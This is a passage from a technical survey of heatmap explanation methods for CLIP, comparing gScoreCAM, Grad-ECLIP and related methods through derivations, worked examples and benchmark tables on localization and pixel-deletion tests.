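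If gScoreCAM's advantage came only from small objects, it should disappear on large regions such as skies and roads. The team tested ten such categories from ADE20K, a dataset of labeled scenes, where the regions cover 17.5 percent of the image on average. gScoreCAM still had the highest average IoU on RN50x16.

| Method | Average IoU, RN50x16 | Average IoU, RN50x4 |
|---|---|---|
| LayerCAM | 0.061 | 0.068 |
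| XGrad-CAM | 0.078 | 0.112 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.102 | 0.105 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.141 | 0.073 |
| GroupCAM | 0.168 | 0.161 |
| ScoreCAM | 0.190 | 0.198 |
| gScoreCAM | 0.216 | 0.211 |

These results are poor, though. Marking the whole image would give an IoU equal to the region's share of the image, which averages about 0.175. Only ScoreCAM and gScoreCAM exceed that, by a small margin.

### Finding an object and covering it

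A box test measures both whether the map is bright in the right place and whether the bright area is the right size. According to the appendix, Grad-CAM's maps cover too little, while ScoreCAM's tend to cover a lot. Later experiments suggest that much of Grad-CAM's error comes from the size of the bright area.

In *On the Explainability of Vision–Language Models in Art History*, Schneider (2026) used RN50x16 to test the methods on paintings, with the best brightness threshold for each method. At an IoU of 0.5, the methods ranked in the same overall order as on COCO. On ArtDL, a dataset of saints and their attributes, Grad-CAM scored 7.0 percent, ScoreCAM 16.7 and gScoreCAM 17.3. On IconArt, where nearly half of the objects cover less than 1 percent of the picture, the scores were 3.6, 10.4 and 11.2.

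Schneider's size groups are more useful than Chen's because Schneider's "small" objects cover less than 1 percent of the picture. The table gives the results on ArtDL at the more lenient IoU threshold of 0.3.

| Method | All | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 26.8 | 10.6 | 38.5 | 27.9 |
| ScoreCAM | 35.6 | 6.7 | 30.6 | 64.6 |
| gScoreCAM | 38.2 | 8.9 | 36.8 | 66.3 |

Grad-CAM is slightly better than gScoreCAM on small and medium objects, but worse overall because it does so badly on large ones. At the stricter IoU threshold of 0.5, gScoreCAM is better on medium objects, with 13.8 percent against Grad-CAM's 9.9 percent. The figures also support Chen's claim that gScoreCAM handles small objects better than ScoreCAM, although both usually miss them.

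Schneider also asked 33 people, most with a basic knowledge of art history, to mark the relevant areas of seven artworks and then rank the heatmaps by how well they matched those areas. ScoreCAM was among the top three of the seven methods and gScoreCAM also did well, while Grad-CAM was near the bottom. People, too, may prefer maps that cover the whole object.

The pointing game checks only whether the heatmap's highest point is inside the object, so how much of the object the map covers doesn't affect the score. Yang and colleagues ran it on PASCAL VOC 2012 with RN50, CLIP's smallest ResNet. Grad-CAM scored 82.9 percent and ScoreCAM 67.3, the reverse of their order in the box tests. The study didn't include gScoreCAM, and RN50 may behave differently from RN50x16. Still, Grad-CAM may be the better choice for a user who only wants to know roughly where CLIP matches "dog" in an image, and it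 is also far faster.

### The drop on the vision transformer

gScoreCAM does much worse on ViT-B/32. According to the main paper, its COCO score falls from 20.83 to 12.73, about level with HilaCAM's 12.82 on the same encoder. HilaCAM is also ahead on ImageNet-v2, by 47.79 to 45.26, and on PartImageNet, by 11.80 to 10.67.

The appendix gives gScoreCAM only 10.10 on COCO in the same setting, and ScoreCAM 10.21. The appendix's average over all the methods matches these lower figures, so they aren't typos, but they may come from a different run. If they are right, gScoreCAM is nearly 3 points behind HilaCAM on this encoder.

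Chen and colleagues write that gScoreCAM outperforms HilaCAM by a large margin, but that margin is between gScoreCAM on RN50x16 and HilaCAM on ViT-B/32. The two encoders differ in architecture, input size and grid (12 by 12 for RN50x16, 7 by 7 for ViT-B/32). Where both methods ran on the same encoder, gScoreCAM had no advantage.

ViT-B/32's coarse grid could plausibly explain some of the drop. A square object of average COCO size is about 2.7 cells wide on RN50x16's grid and 1.5 cells wide on ViT-B/32's. If the predicted box extends half a cell too far on every side, the IoU is about 0.53 for RN50x16 and 0.37 for ViT-B/32, and only the first counts as correct.

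Two results suggest that the grid is not the main cause. On COCO, gScoreCAM did slightly better with RN50x4 than with RN50x16, although RN50x4 has a smaller input and a 9 by 9 grid instead of 12 by 12. In Schneider's test, the transformer method LeGrad on ViT-B/32 beat gScoreCAM on RN50x16 by 25.5 to 17.3 percent on ArtDL and by 13.7 to 11.2 percent on IconArt, so a 7 by 7 grid can support better boxes than gScoreCAM gets from a 12 by 12 one, at least on paintings. It seems more likely that the transformer's token channels make poor masks. Selecting 300 channels also filters out a smaller share on ViT-B/32, where it keeps 39 percent of the 768 channels instead of a tenth.

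### An apple labeled "iPod"

Chen and colleagues also used gScoreCAM to reinterpret a well-known failure of CLIP. Goh and colleagues reported in 2021 that attaching a piece of paper with a word on it to an object can make CLIP misclassify the object. In Chen's example, CLIP gives a picture of an apple a probability of 85.6 percent for "Granny Smith" and 0.4 percent for "iPod". When the apple has a paper label reading "iPod", the probabilities change to 0.1 percent for "Granny Smith" and 99.7 percent for "iPod".

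The team made heatmaps of the labeled apple for several texts, including "Granny Smith", "iPod" and "background". They concluded from these that CLIP can tell the apple, the "iPod" and the background apart. They think CLIP answers wrongly only because the scene contains several objects and the task allows just one label.

The probabilities exaggerate the difference between the texts. "iPod" scores only about 0.07 higher in cosine similarity, so a low probability for "Granny Smith" doesn't mean that CLIP has failed to detect the apple.

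The scene contains the word "iPod" but no iPod. A heatmap for "iPod" that highlights the label shows that the label raises the score, as Goh's team had found, but not that CLIP distinguishes a written word from the thing it names.

gScoreCAM's masking also limits what the "Granny Smith" map can show. If a channel covers the apple but not the paper, the masked image hides the label, and CLIP already recognized the apple without a label. The heatmap can therefore highlight the apple even if CLIP misclassifies the image when both are visible. To test the team's explanation, one could check whether CLIP scores "an apple with a paper label" above "an apple and an iPod" for the labeled apple, and below it for a photograph of an apple next to a real iPod.

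## Grad-ECLIP: channel and spatial weights from the last attention layer

Zhao and colleagues first published Grad-ECLIP in *Gradient-based Visual Explanation for Transformer-based CLIP* (2024) and later expanded the derivation. In CLIP's vision transformers, the final block's attention layer is the last place where the patches affect the score. There, [CLS] collects a weighted sum of the patches' value vectors, which Grad-ECLIP uses as its feature maps. Like other class activation maps, the heatmap is a weighted sum of channels, but Grad-ECLIP also gives each patch a spatial weight that depends on how well the patch's key matches [CLS]'s query.

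### From the image embedding to the last attention layer

Each transformer block adds the output of its attention layer to the [CLS] token. Write $x$ for the [CLS] token as it enters the last block and $o$ for what the attention layer adds to it. Zhao and colleagues leave out the MLP that follows and treat the remaining steps to the image embedding as a linear projection $P$. The embedding then splits into two parts:

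$$F_I \approx P(x + o) = Px + Po$$

The token $x$ came out of the previous block, so it splits in the same way. Repeating this through all $N$ blocks gives

$$F_I \approx P x_{\text{start}} + \sum_{l=1}^{N} P\,o^{(l)}$$

where $x_{\text{start}}$ is the [CLS] token before the first block and $o^{(l)}$ is the attention output at [CLS] in block $l$. If both embeddings have length 1, the CLIP score is their dot product, so it splits into one partial score per block. For images, Grad-ECLIP uses only the last block, where $o = o^{(N)}$.

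That attention output is the usual weighted sum of values, $o = \sum_i a_i v_i$. The query $q$ comes from [CLS], and the attention weights $a_i$ are the softmax of $q \cdot k_i/\sqrt{C}$, where $C$ is the number of channels. The sum includes [CLS] as token 0.

To get the channel weights, Zhao's team approximates the score as a weighted sum of the channels of $o$ and chooses the weights so that the approximation has the same gradient as the score. The solution is the gradient itself:

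$$w_c = \frac{\partial S}{\partial o_c}$$

Substituting the sum of values for $o$ and swapping the order of the sums, as in the original CAM, gives one term per token:

$$S \approx \sum_c w_c \sum_i a_i v_{ic} = \sum_i a_i \sum_c w_c v_{ic}$$

Grad-CAM has to average the gradients of all positions, whereas Grad-ECLIP has only one gradient because the values have already merged into the single vector $o$.

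The inner sum, $w \cdot v_i$, is the derivative of the score with respect to $a_i$, the attention weight from [CLS] to patch $i$. Raising $a_i$ slightly adds a little of $v_i$ to $o$, which changes the score at the rate $w \cdot v_i$. Cui and Fan (2026) prove this in *Debunking Grad-ECLIP* and use it to build an equivalent method, Attention-ECLIP, which computes this derivative directly. They tested both methods by deleting and inserting pixels in 1,000 ImageNet images. At every step, their classification accuracies were within 0.6 percentage points of each other, and they attribute the differences to rounding, implementation details and randomness in the test.

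This makes Grad-ECLIP similar to LeGrad, which uses the gradients of attention weights in every layer. Bousselham and colleagues report that some tokens receive a lot of attention although the gradient of the score with respect to that attention is almost zero. They think these tokens help stabilize the network's internal computations and carry little meaning. If such a token occurs in the last layer, $w \cdot v_i$ is close to zero, so Grad-ECLIP leaves its patch dark even though [CLS] attends to it.

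### The spatial weight

The derivation suggests using the attention weight $a_i$ as the spatial weight $\lambda_i$. Zhao and colleagues tried this and found that the softmax put almost all the attention on a few patches. The resulting maps looked like the raw attention, which is the same for every text.

They therefore replaced the softmax with what they call a loosened attention map. It uses the similarities $s_i = q \cdot k_i$, rescaled so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1:

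$$\lambda_i = \frac{s_i - \min_j s_j}{\max_j s_j - \min_j s_j}$$

The finished map is

$$H_i = \text{ReLU}\!\left(\sum_c w_c\, \lambda_i\, v_{ic}\right)$$

The spatial weight can't be negative, so it can reduce or remove a patch's contribution but can't turn evidence against the text into evidence for it. It also doesn't depend on the text, since CLIP computes the query and the keys from the image alone, so all the differences between the maps for "dog" and "car" on the same photograph come from the channel weights $w$.

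Softmax and rescaling both keep the order of the similarities, but the published code adds another step. According to Cui and Fan, it scales the query and the keys to length 1 before multiplying them, so the similarity becomes a cosine and a key's length no longer counts. This can reverse the order of two patches. In their example, the query is $(1, 0)$ and the keys are $(0.8, 0.6)$ and $(1.414, 1.414)$. The dot products are 0.8 and 1.414, so [CLS] pays more attention to the second patch. The cosines are 0.8 and about 0.71, so rescaling gives the first patch a spatial weight of 1 and the second a weight of 0. (Cui and Fan give the first weight as about 8.60, which is impossible on a scale from 0 to 1, but the reversal is real.)

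### A worked example

Suppose there are two channels, with weights $w = (2, -1)$, and three patches, with values $v_1 = (1, 0)$, $v_2 = (1, 1)$ and $v_3 = (0, 1)$. The first channel raises the image-text score and the second lowers it. The products $w \cdot v_i$ are 2, 1 and −1. Let the similarities, already divided by $\sqrt{C}$, be 8, 6 and 0, and ignore [CLS]'s attention to itself.

| | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 |
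|---|---|---|---|
| $w \cdot v_i$ | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Similarity | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| $\lambda_i$, softmax | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.0003 |
| $\lambda_i$, rescaled | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Map with softmax | 1.76 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Map with rescaled similarities | 2 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Map with $\lambda_i = 1$ | 2 | 1 | 0 |

With the softmax, the second patch is 7 percent as bright as the first, so it would barely show in a heatmap. Rescaling raises this to 38 percent, and dropping the spatial weight raises it to 50 percent.

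The second patch may well show part of the object, in which case the rescaled map fits the object better. But the map also makes the patch's relative contribution to $o$ look more than five times as large as it is. The softmax weights determine how much of each value goes into $o$, and [CLS] attends only weakly to this patch. The rescaled map therefore no longer shows how much each patch contributed to the attention layer's output. It is closer to a map of where more attention would raise the score, scaled down where the key matches the query poorly.

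Rescaling always gives the patch with the lowest similarity a spatial weight of 0, whatever its value vector. If the third patch had the same value vector as the first, $(1, 0)$, it would be as bright as the first with $\lambda_i = 1$ but completely dark with rescaled similarities. Rescaling removes background noise if the background patches have the lowest similarities, but it can also hide an object whose patches have low similarity to [CLS].

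### One attention head instead of twelve

The last attention layer of ViT-B/16 has 768 channels, split into 12 heads of 64. Each head has its own softmax, so one head can attend to a dog while another attends to the grass. To compute its maps, Grad-ECLIP reruns this layer with a single head, which applies one softmax to similarities computed from all 768 channels.

Zhao and colleagues support this choice with maps for each head and for all the heads together. The maps for each head highlighted different regions, many of them outside the object named in the text. Maps made with all the heads included some of the object's surroundings, while those made with a single head concentrated on the object.

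Using a single head can also make the attention sparser. The dot product over 768 channels is the sum of the 12 heads' dot products, and the layer divides it by $\sqrt{768}$ instead of $\sqrt{64}$, so the result is $\sqrt{12}$, or about 3.5, times the average of the heads' scaled matches. Suppose every head has scaled matches of 2, 1 and 0 for three patches, which give attention weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. With a single head, the matches become 6.9, 3.5 and 0, and the weights become 0.97, 0.03 and 0.001. When the heads disagree, averaging their matches pushes the weights back toward being even. Still, some of the sparsity that the loosened weights are meant to correct may come from using one head.

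The change also makes CLIP much less accurate. Cui and Fan had CLIP classify 10,000 ImageNet-V2 images with a single head in the last image layer. Top-1 accuracy fell from 55.90 to 2.22 percent, and top-5 accuracy from 83.39 to 5.23 percent. In one of their examples, an image originally scored 35.06 with its own caption and 16.26 with another image's caption. With the single head, its own caption scored only 17.50, lower than the other caption's 22.53.

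They conclude that Grad-ECLIP explains a different and much worse model, and that an explanation should be faithful to the original. They also say they wrote the paper because reviewers kept asking them to compare their own methods with Grad-ECLIP. The accuracy figures are still striking, and Zhao's team doesn't report how the single head affects CLIP's accuracy.

Using a single head could damage the maps much less than it damages the accuracy. The number of heads doesn't affect $v_i$, because the layer computes its queries, keys and values before dividing them among heads. It doesn't affect $\lambda_i$ either, because the formula uses the similarity over all channels. The single head can change the map only by changing $o$, and therefore the point at which the gradient $w$ is computed.

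If the steps after the attention layer were linear, the gradient would be

$$w = P^{\top}\,\frac{t - S\,u}{\lVert F_I \rVert}$$

where $u$ and $t$ are the image and text embeddings scaled to length 1. Only $u$, $S$ and $\lVert F_I \rVert$ depend on the attention output. The length changes just the brightness, and $S$ is between about 0.14 and 0.35 in Cui and Fan's examples, so the text embedding $t$ dominates the numerator. The channel weights therefore come mostly from the text and the projection, and they could be nearly right even if the attention output is bad enough to ruin classification. CLIP's real final steps are not linear, so the actual change in $w$ could be larger.

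This would help explain why the maps look good although the modified model does so badly, which puzzles Cui and Fan. They offer a similar explanation, arguing that the gradient shows where the model should attend, while the loosened weights reduce the influence of where it actually attends. To illustrate this, they kept the modified model fixed except for its last-layer attention weights, which they adjusted step by step to raise the score. As the score rose, maps made by multiplying the actual attention weights by their gradients improved.

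The Grad-ECLIP paper's second principle is that explanations should match the model's performance, so a model that matches images and texts badly should get a bad map. This is less convincing than the demand for faithfulness. Even when an image's score for "dog" is low, the dog may be the part of the image that raises the score most, and in that case a map that highlights the dog is correct.

Computing $w$ with CLIP's own 12 heads and leaving the rest of the method unchanged would avoid most of the first objection. The maps might then include more of the surroundings, as they did when Zhao's team used several heads. If those surroundings affect CLIP's score, the tidier single-head map is less faithful than the multi-head map.

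### How well the approximations hold

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, split CLIP's image embedding by layer too, but they keep the MLPs:

$$F_I = P x_{\text{start}} + \sum_{l} P\,o^{(l)} + \sum_{l} P\,m^{(l)}$$

Here $m^{(l)}$ is what the MLP in block $l$ adds to [CLS]. To see how much these terms matter, the team replaced all of them in OpenCLIP models with their averages over ImageNet's validation images and measured how well the models still classified those images. Accuracy fell by 3.2 points on ViT-B/16, from 70.2 to 67.0 percent, but by only 1.1 points on the larger ViT-L/14 and 1.7 on ViT-H/14.

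Leaving out the MLP terms therefore seems a fairly mild approximation, at least for telling classes apart. The test doesn't show that the terms are small, since a large term that is the same for every image would also pass. It also covers only what the MLPs add directly to the final [CLS] token, and leaves in place their effect on the input to later attention layers.

The last MLP still affects Grad-ECLIP's maps because $w$ is computed from the gradient of the full score with respect to $o$, and a change in $o$ passes through that MLP before reaching the embedding.

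Grad-ECLIP's image maps also leave out every attention layer except the last. When Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the attention outputs of the early layers with averages, accuracy hardly changed until they reached the last four layers, where it dropped sharply. The maps use only one of these four. But adding earlier layers made the maps less faithful in tests by Zhao's team. So some earlier layers matter to the embedding, but their values and gradients may be a poor guide to which parts of the image matter.

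The projection is not linear either, because the layer normalization before it divides the [CLS] token by a standard deviation that depends on the token. The appendix to the 2023 version of *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* takes the mean and standard deviation from the forward pass and treats them as constants. The normalization then only rescales the channels and adds constants, so the embedding splits exactly into its parts. Grad-ECLIP's gradient is also taken through the mean and standard deviation, so its weights include the effect that changes to the token have on the normalization.

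### Contributions that sum to zero

In Grad-ECLIP's derivation, the sum of the tokens' contributions, $\sum_i a_i\, w \cdot v_i$, stands for the score. Yet the weights match only the score's gradient, not its value, and for a cosine this makes a large difference. Suppose that the projection is linear and that the embedding comes from the attention output alone, so $F_I = Po$. The gradient of a cosine is orthogonal to the image embedding, which gives

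$$\sum_i a_i\, w \cdot v_i = w \cdot o = \nabla_{F_I} S \cdot Po = \nabla_{F_I} S \cdot F_I = 0$$

So before the ReLU and the rescaling of the similarities, the contributions sum to zero, whatever the score is.

For example, if two patches each have an attention weight of 0.5, their values are $(6, 0)$ and $(0, 8)$, and $P$ leaves vectors unchanged, then the image embedding is $(3, 4)$. With a text embedding of $(1, 0)$, the score and its gradient are the same as in the Grad-CAM example, 0.6 and $(0.128, -0.096)$. The first patch contributes $0.5 \times 6 \times 0.128 = 0.384$ and the second $0.5 \times 8 \times (-0.096) = -0.384$.

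With the embedding's length held fixed at 5, the gradient would be $(0.2, 0)$ and the contributions would be 0.6 and 0, which add up to the score. In a map based on the cosine, however, the attention-weighted average of $w \cdot v_i$ is zero, so the ReLU keeps the patches that support the text more than average.

In a vision transformer, the block also adds the attention output to the incoming token $x$. If everything else is linear, the contributions sum to $-w \cdot x$, which can be positive or negative. Using a dot product with the text as the target wouldn't make them sum to the score. Layer normalization also removes the token's length, so the gradient at the final [CLS] token is orthogonal to that token with either target.

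The brightness of a patch in a Grad-ECLIP map is therefore not its share of the CLIP score, even before the loosened weights change the brightness. A patch twice as bright as another doesn't necessarily account for twice as much of the score.

### The link to Grad-CAM

Grad-ECLIP looks quite different from Grad-CAM, but a calculation from their definitions shows that the two can produce almost the same map. Take Grad-CAM at the tokens after the first layer normalization of the last block, where Lin and colleagues apply it, and average the gradients over the patches. Write $y_i$ for these tokens. The attention layer computes keys and values from them with learned matrices and offsets:

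$$k_i = W_K y_i + b_K, \qquad v_i = W_V y_i + b_V$$

A patch can affect the score only through its value and its key. With a single head, the gradient at patch $j$ is

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial y_j} = a_j W_V^{\top} w + r_j\,\frac{W_K^{\top} q}{\sqrt{C}}, \qquad r_j = a_j\, w \cdot (v_j - o)$$

The first term is the effect through the value, and the second is the effect through the key, where $r_j$ measures how the score changes when the key matches the query better.

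A better match for one token takes attention away from the others, so over all the tokens, including [CLS], these responses cancel:

$$\sum_{j=0}^{n} r_j = w \cdot \sum_{j=0}^{n} a_j v_j - w \cdot o = 0$$

Grad-CAM's average covers only the patches. If [CLS] pays little attention to itself, $a_0$ is close to zero and so, normally, is $r_0$. The key terms of the patches then almost cancel, and their attention weights add up to almost 1. What remains is the value term:

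$$\alpha \approx \frac{1}{n} W_V^{\top} w$$

Multiplying this by each patch token gives Grad-CAM's map before the ReLU:

$$\alpha \cdot y_i \approx \frac{1}{n}\left(w \cdot W_V y_i\right) = \frac{1}{n}\left(w \cdot v_i - w \cdot b_V\right)$$

This is Grad-ECLIP's map with $\lambda_i = 1$, apart from the overall brightness and a constant that is the same for every patch.

The constant matters once the ReLU sets negative values to zero. In the example with $w = (2, -1)$, an offset of $b_V = (0.5, -0.2)$ would give $w \cdot b_V = 1.2$. The three patches' values of 2, 1 and −1 would become 0.8, −0.2 and −2.2, which keeps them in the same order. But Grad-CAM would then show only the first patch, while Grad-ECLIP with $\lambda_i = 1$ shows the first two.

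With several heads, the same cancellation happens in each head, as long as the attention weight from [CLS] to itself is small in every head. Both methods must also use the same number of heads, because otherwise they take the gradient $w$ at different attention outputs.

It isn't certain that [CLS] attends to itself so little. Gandelsman and colleagues found that CLIP's accuracy hardly changed when they replaced [CLS]'s contribution to itself with its average across images. Low attention would explain this, but so would a large contribution that barely varies between images. If $a_0$ is large, the leftover key term adds a multiple of the patch's query-key similarity to Grad-CAM's map, and the two methods can differ noticeably.

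When Zhao and colleagues compared Grad-ECLIP with Grad-CAM, they took Grad-CAM's tokens from just before the layer normalization. The calculation doesn't apply there, because the normalization changes each patch's gradient differently and the key terms no longer cancel. Much of the difference they found could therefore come from where they applied Grad-CAM. One could test this by running Grad-CAM after the normalization, with the cosine as the target, and comparing it with Grad-ECLIP without the spatial weight, but they didn't include that comparison.

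If the two turned out nearly equal, Grad-ECLIP's main addition to a well-placed Grad-CAM would be the spatial weight, along with the single head and a different zero point for the ReLU.

### The ResNet version

CLIP's ResNets end in an attention pooling layer, which Grad-ECLIP can use in place of the last transformer block. The values come from the positions of the last feature maps, and $w$ is the gradient at the pooled output.

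The derivation suits the ResNets better than the vision transformers it was written for. In the ResNets, a linear projection maps the pooled output directly to the image embedding, with no MLP, layer normalization or incoming token to add. When the target is a cosine, the contributions should therefore sum to zero almost exactly, apart from any constant term in the projection. Some position must then have a positive $w \cdot v_i$, unless all these products are zero or the positive ones belong to the extra token made from the average. This makes a blank map less likely than with Grad-CAM, whose negative channel weights can leave the whole map blank.

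Grad-ECLIP is less closely related to Grad-CAM here, because a change at one position also changes the query, which adds a term to Grad-CAM's weights that doesn't cancel. Zhao and colleagues give no scores for this version, but they show a few maps for RN50. In these, Grad-CAM highlights similar parts of the objects to Grad-ECLIP but has more background noise.

### Explaining the text

Grad-ECLIP can also show which words contribute to the score. It keeps the image embedding fixed and backpropagates the gradient through the text encoder. The end-of-text token replaces [CLS], and each text token, instead of each image patch, gets a value $H_i$.

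For text, Zhao and colleagues add up the maps from the last eight layers. They tested different numbers of layers by deleting and inserting words in order of importance and measuring image-text retrieval, and eight gave the best combined result. In earlier layers, the marker's vector also affects the queries of later layers, so the gradient includes indirect effects that the derivation leaves out.

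The single head is less harmful in the text encoder. Cui and Fan found that using it in the last text layer lowered top-1 accuracy on ImageNet-V2 from 55.90 to 51.93 percent, and using it in all eight layers lowered accuracy to 31.29 percent. The text maps therefore also come from a considerably weaker model.

For "A dog is playing with frisbee", the most important words were "dog" and "frisbee". Zhao's team then calculated the average importance of each of the 1,000 most frequent words in a set of COCO captions and compared it with people's ratings of how concrete the word was. More concrete words tended to be more important, and concreteness accounted for 32 percent of the variation in importance. COCO captions describe visible things, so abstract words may matter more in other kinds of text.

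Grad-ECLIP also works on ordinary vision transformer classifiers and on BLIP, another model that matches images with text. It doesn't work directly on ALBEF. The derivation assumes a roughly linear relationship between an encoder's last attention output and the final embedding, and ALBEF's additional attention layers break that relationship.

### A version for skin lesions

Kamal and Oates (2025), in *MedGrad E-CLIP*, adapted the method for photographs of skin lesions. They argue that Grad-ECLIP's spatial weight favors the dominant regions of an image and misses small details that matter for a diagnosis. Their version keeps the channel weights but replaces $\lambda_i$ with the local entropy of the image:

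$$H_i = \text{ReLU}\!\left(\sum_c w_c\, v_{ic}\, e_i\right)$$

The weight $e_i$ is an entropy that measures how varied the gray levels are in a small disk around a point. Entropy is usually defined as $-\sum_g p_g \log_2 p_g$, where $p_g$ is the share of pixels in the disk with gray level $g$. It is 0 for a uniform patch of skin and 1 for a disk split evenly between two gray levels. Kamal and Oates describe $v$ as pixel values, but it presumably still stands for the value vectors, since the channel weights wouldn't fit anything else.

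The team trained CLIP's ViT-B/16 on two collections of lesion images, which raised its accuracy on 1,215 test samples from 2.06 to 80.08 percent. They compared maps from Grad-CAM, Grad-ECLIP and their own method by eye. They report that their method picked up details Grad-ECLIP missed, such as a light brown area at the edge of a mole. They acknowledge that it sometimes highlights too much outside the intended region, and they left deletion and insertion tests for future work.

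Entropy depends only on the photograph, so it is the same for every text and every model. Hairs, skin texture and the edge of a lesion all have varied gray levels, and the method brightens them wherever $w \cdot v_i$ is positive, even if their attention weights in CLIP are low. Grad-ECLIP's own spatial weight differs from the softmax attention, but unlike entropy, it is computed from CLIP's queries and keys. A dermatologist might find the extra detail useful, but it is weak evidence that the model relied on those features.

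## How Grad-ECLIP performs on localization and pixel deletion

Most of the evidence on Grad-ECLIP comes from its designers, Zhao and colleagues, who compared it with seven other heatmap methods on CLIP's ViT-B/16 and updated their results in May 2026. Grad-ECLIP was the best at picking out the pixels that CLIP relies on and at placing the heatmap's brightest point on the named object, but not at covering the whole object.

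One of the baselines is Grad-CAM, applied to the output of the penultimate block. The others are:

- **Raw attention**, the attention from [CLS] to each patch in the last layer.
- **Rollout**, which combines the attention maps of all layers. Like raw attention, it gives the same map for every text.
- **HilaCAM**, which also combines attention maps but weights them by gradients. Zhao's team calls it GAME.
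- **MaskCLIP**, which passes each patch's value vector through the network's last linear steps and compares the result with the text embedding.
- **CLIPSurgery**, which makes a similar comparison after changing part of CLIP's architecture.
- **M2IB**, which searches for a compressed version of the features that keeps what image and text have in common.

### Deletion, insertion and IMD

The deletion test removes an image's pixels in order of their brightness on the heatmap, starting with the brightest. Each step removes 0.5 percent of the pixels, or about as many as one patch contains, and CLIP classifies what is left. The insertion test starts from an empty image and adds the pixels in the same order. Both run for 100 steps. If $\text{Acc}^{(n)}$ is CLIP's accuracy after step $n$, the scores are

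$$\text{Deletion} = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{n=1}^{100} \text{Acc}^{(n)}_{\text{del}}, \qquad \text{Insertion} = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{n=1}^{100} \text{Acc}^{(n)}_{\text{ins}}$$

and insertion minus deletion (IMD) is the difference between them. If a map has found the pixels that matter, accuracy falls quickly in the first test and rises quickly in the second, so a higher IMD is better.

Removing and adding pixels in random order would normally give a negative IMD, not zero, because the 100 steps cover only half of the image. Until the last step, the deletion image has more pixels left than the insertion image has gained. After 20 steps, for example, the deletion image has 90 percent of its pixels and the insertion image has 10 percent. The results don't include a random order, so we can't tell from a negative score whether a method is worse than chance.

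### Results on ImageNet and COCO

Grad-ECLIP had an IMD of 0.137 on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, with the true class name as the text, compared with 0.070 for CLIPSurgery and −0.074 for Grad-CAM. The table gives rounded scores from the 2025 version of the paper for all the methods.

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | IMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.246 | 0.384 | 0.14 |
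| Grad-ECLIP without the spatial weight | 0.254 | 0.372 | 0.12 |
| CLIPSurgery | 0.312 | 0.383 | 0.07 |
| MaskCLIP | 0.285 | 0.334 | 0.05 |
| HilaCAM | 0.336 | 0.361 | 0.03 |
| M2IB | 0.363 | 0.335 | −0.03 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.342 | 0.268 | −0.07 |
| Rollout | 0.408 | 0.280 | −0.13 |
| Raw attention | 0.383 | 0.249 | −0.13 |

Grad-ECLIP's lead over CLIPSurgery comes almost entirely from the deletion test. The two are level on insertion, except that CLIPSurgery is slightly ahead if a correct answer only has to be among CLIP's top five. Zhao and colleagues explain that CLIPSurgery gives nearly the same high value to the whole object. The deletion test then removes the object's pixels in a fairly arbitrary order, and the most important ones may stay in the image for many steps.

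Using the true class name helps the heatmap, because CLIP may not have recognized the object. The team also made maps for the class that CLIP predicted. With these maps, every text-specific method had a lower IMD, but Grad-ECLIP still had the highest, at 0.113, compared with 0.051 for CLIPSurgery and −0.099 for Grad-CAM.

The reported p-values are below 0.001 for most of these comparisons, but they are not very informative. The tests pair the two methods' accuracies at each of the curve's 100 steps and treat the steps as independent observations, although neighboring steps use almost the same images. Such a test can show that one curve is consistently above the other, but not that the difference would recur with new photographs. The size of the dataset is better evidence, because with 50,000 images the sampling error of an accuracy is only about 0.2 percentage points. A gap of nearly 7 points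 in IMD is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance.

Another limitation is that each map explains the cosine for one text, while accuracy depends on how that cosine compares with the cosines for 999 other texts. A region that raises the cosine equally for every class could be bright on the map, but removing it would not change how the classes rank.

The team repeated the test on COCO with full captions. The task was to find the right image for a caption (image retrieval) or the right caption for an image (text retrieval), and the score was the share of cases in which the right one ranked first. Grad-ECLIP's IMD was 0.033 for image retrieval and 0.051 for text retrieval. MaskCLIP was second with 0.010 and 0.038. CLIPSurgery, the runner-up on ImageNet, fell to −0.038 and −0.061, and Grad-CAM had −0.069 and −0.101.

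Grad-ECLIP's lead was less consistent on COCO. For text retrieval, MaskCLIP did slightly better on deletion (0.152 against 0.155), and HilaCAM did slightly better on insertion (0.210 against 0.206).

To test Grad-ECLIP's word maps, the team deleted or inserted five words, one at a time. Grad-ECLIP's IMD was 0.030 for image retrieval and 0.077 for text retrieval, against 0.006 and 0.022 for HilaCAM, the best baseline. But the team chose how many text layers to use based on results from the same data. With only the last layer, the scores would be −0.006 and 0.011, both below HilaCAM's. With two layers, Grad-ECLIP is ahead, so its lead doesn't depend on using the best number of layers.

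### Locating objects

To test localization, Zhao and colleagues used ImageNet-S, which provides outlines of the objects in 12,419 ImageNet photographs. Let $h_i$ be the heatmap's value at pixel $i$, $O$ the set of pixels in the object, and $B$ the bright area when the heatmap serves as a rough segmentation. Three of their measures are

$$\text{hit} = \mathbf{1}\big[\arg\max_i h_i \in O\big], \qquad \text{energy} = \frac{\sum_{i \in O} h_i}{\sum_i h_i}, \qquad \text{mask IoU} = \frac{|B \cap O|}{|B \cup O|}$$

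The pointing game score is the share of images with a hit. Its energy version is the share of the map's total brightness inside the object, and mask IoU measures how well the bright area matches the object's outline. The team also reports average precision, which is high when the object's pixels are brighter than the background's. It depends only on how the pixels rank by brightness, so it needs no brightness threshold.

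| Method | Pointing game | Energy | Average precision | Mask IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.890 | 0.600 | 0.566 | 0.287 |
| Grad-ECLIP without the spatial weight | 0.836 | 0.441 | 0.516 | 0.331 |
| CLIPSurgery | 0.576 | 0.398 | 0.461 | 0.347 |
| HilaCAM | 0.471 | 0.444 | 0.407 | 0.089 |
| MaskCLIP | 0.404 | 0.141 | 0.456 | 0.248 |
| M2IB | 0.264 | 0.356 | 0.400 | 0.147 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.185 | 0.315 | 0.405 | 0.125 |
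| Rollout | 0.138 | 0.284 | 0.335 | 0.011 |
| Raw attention | 0.122 | 0.132 | 0.288 | 0.001 |

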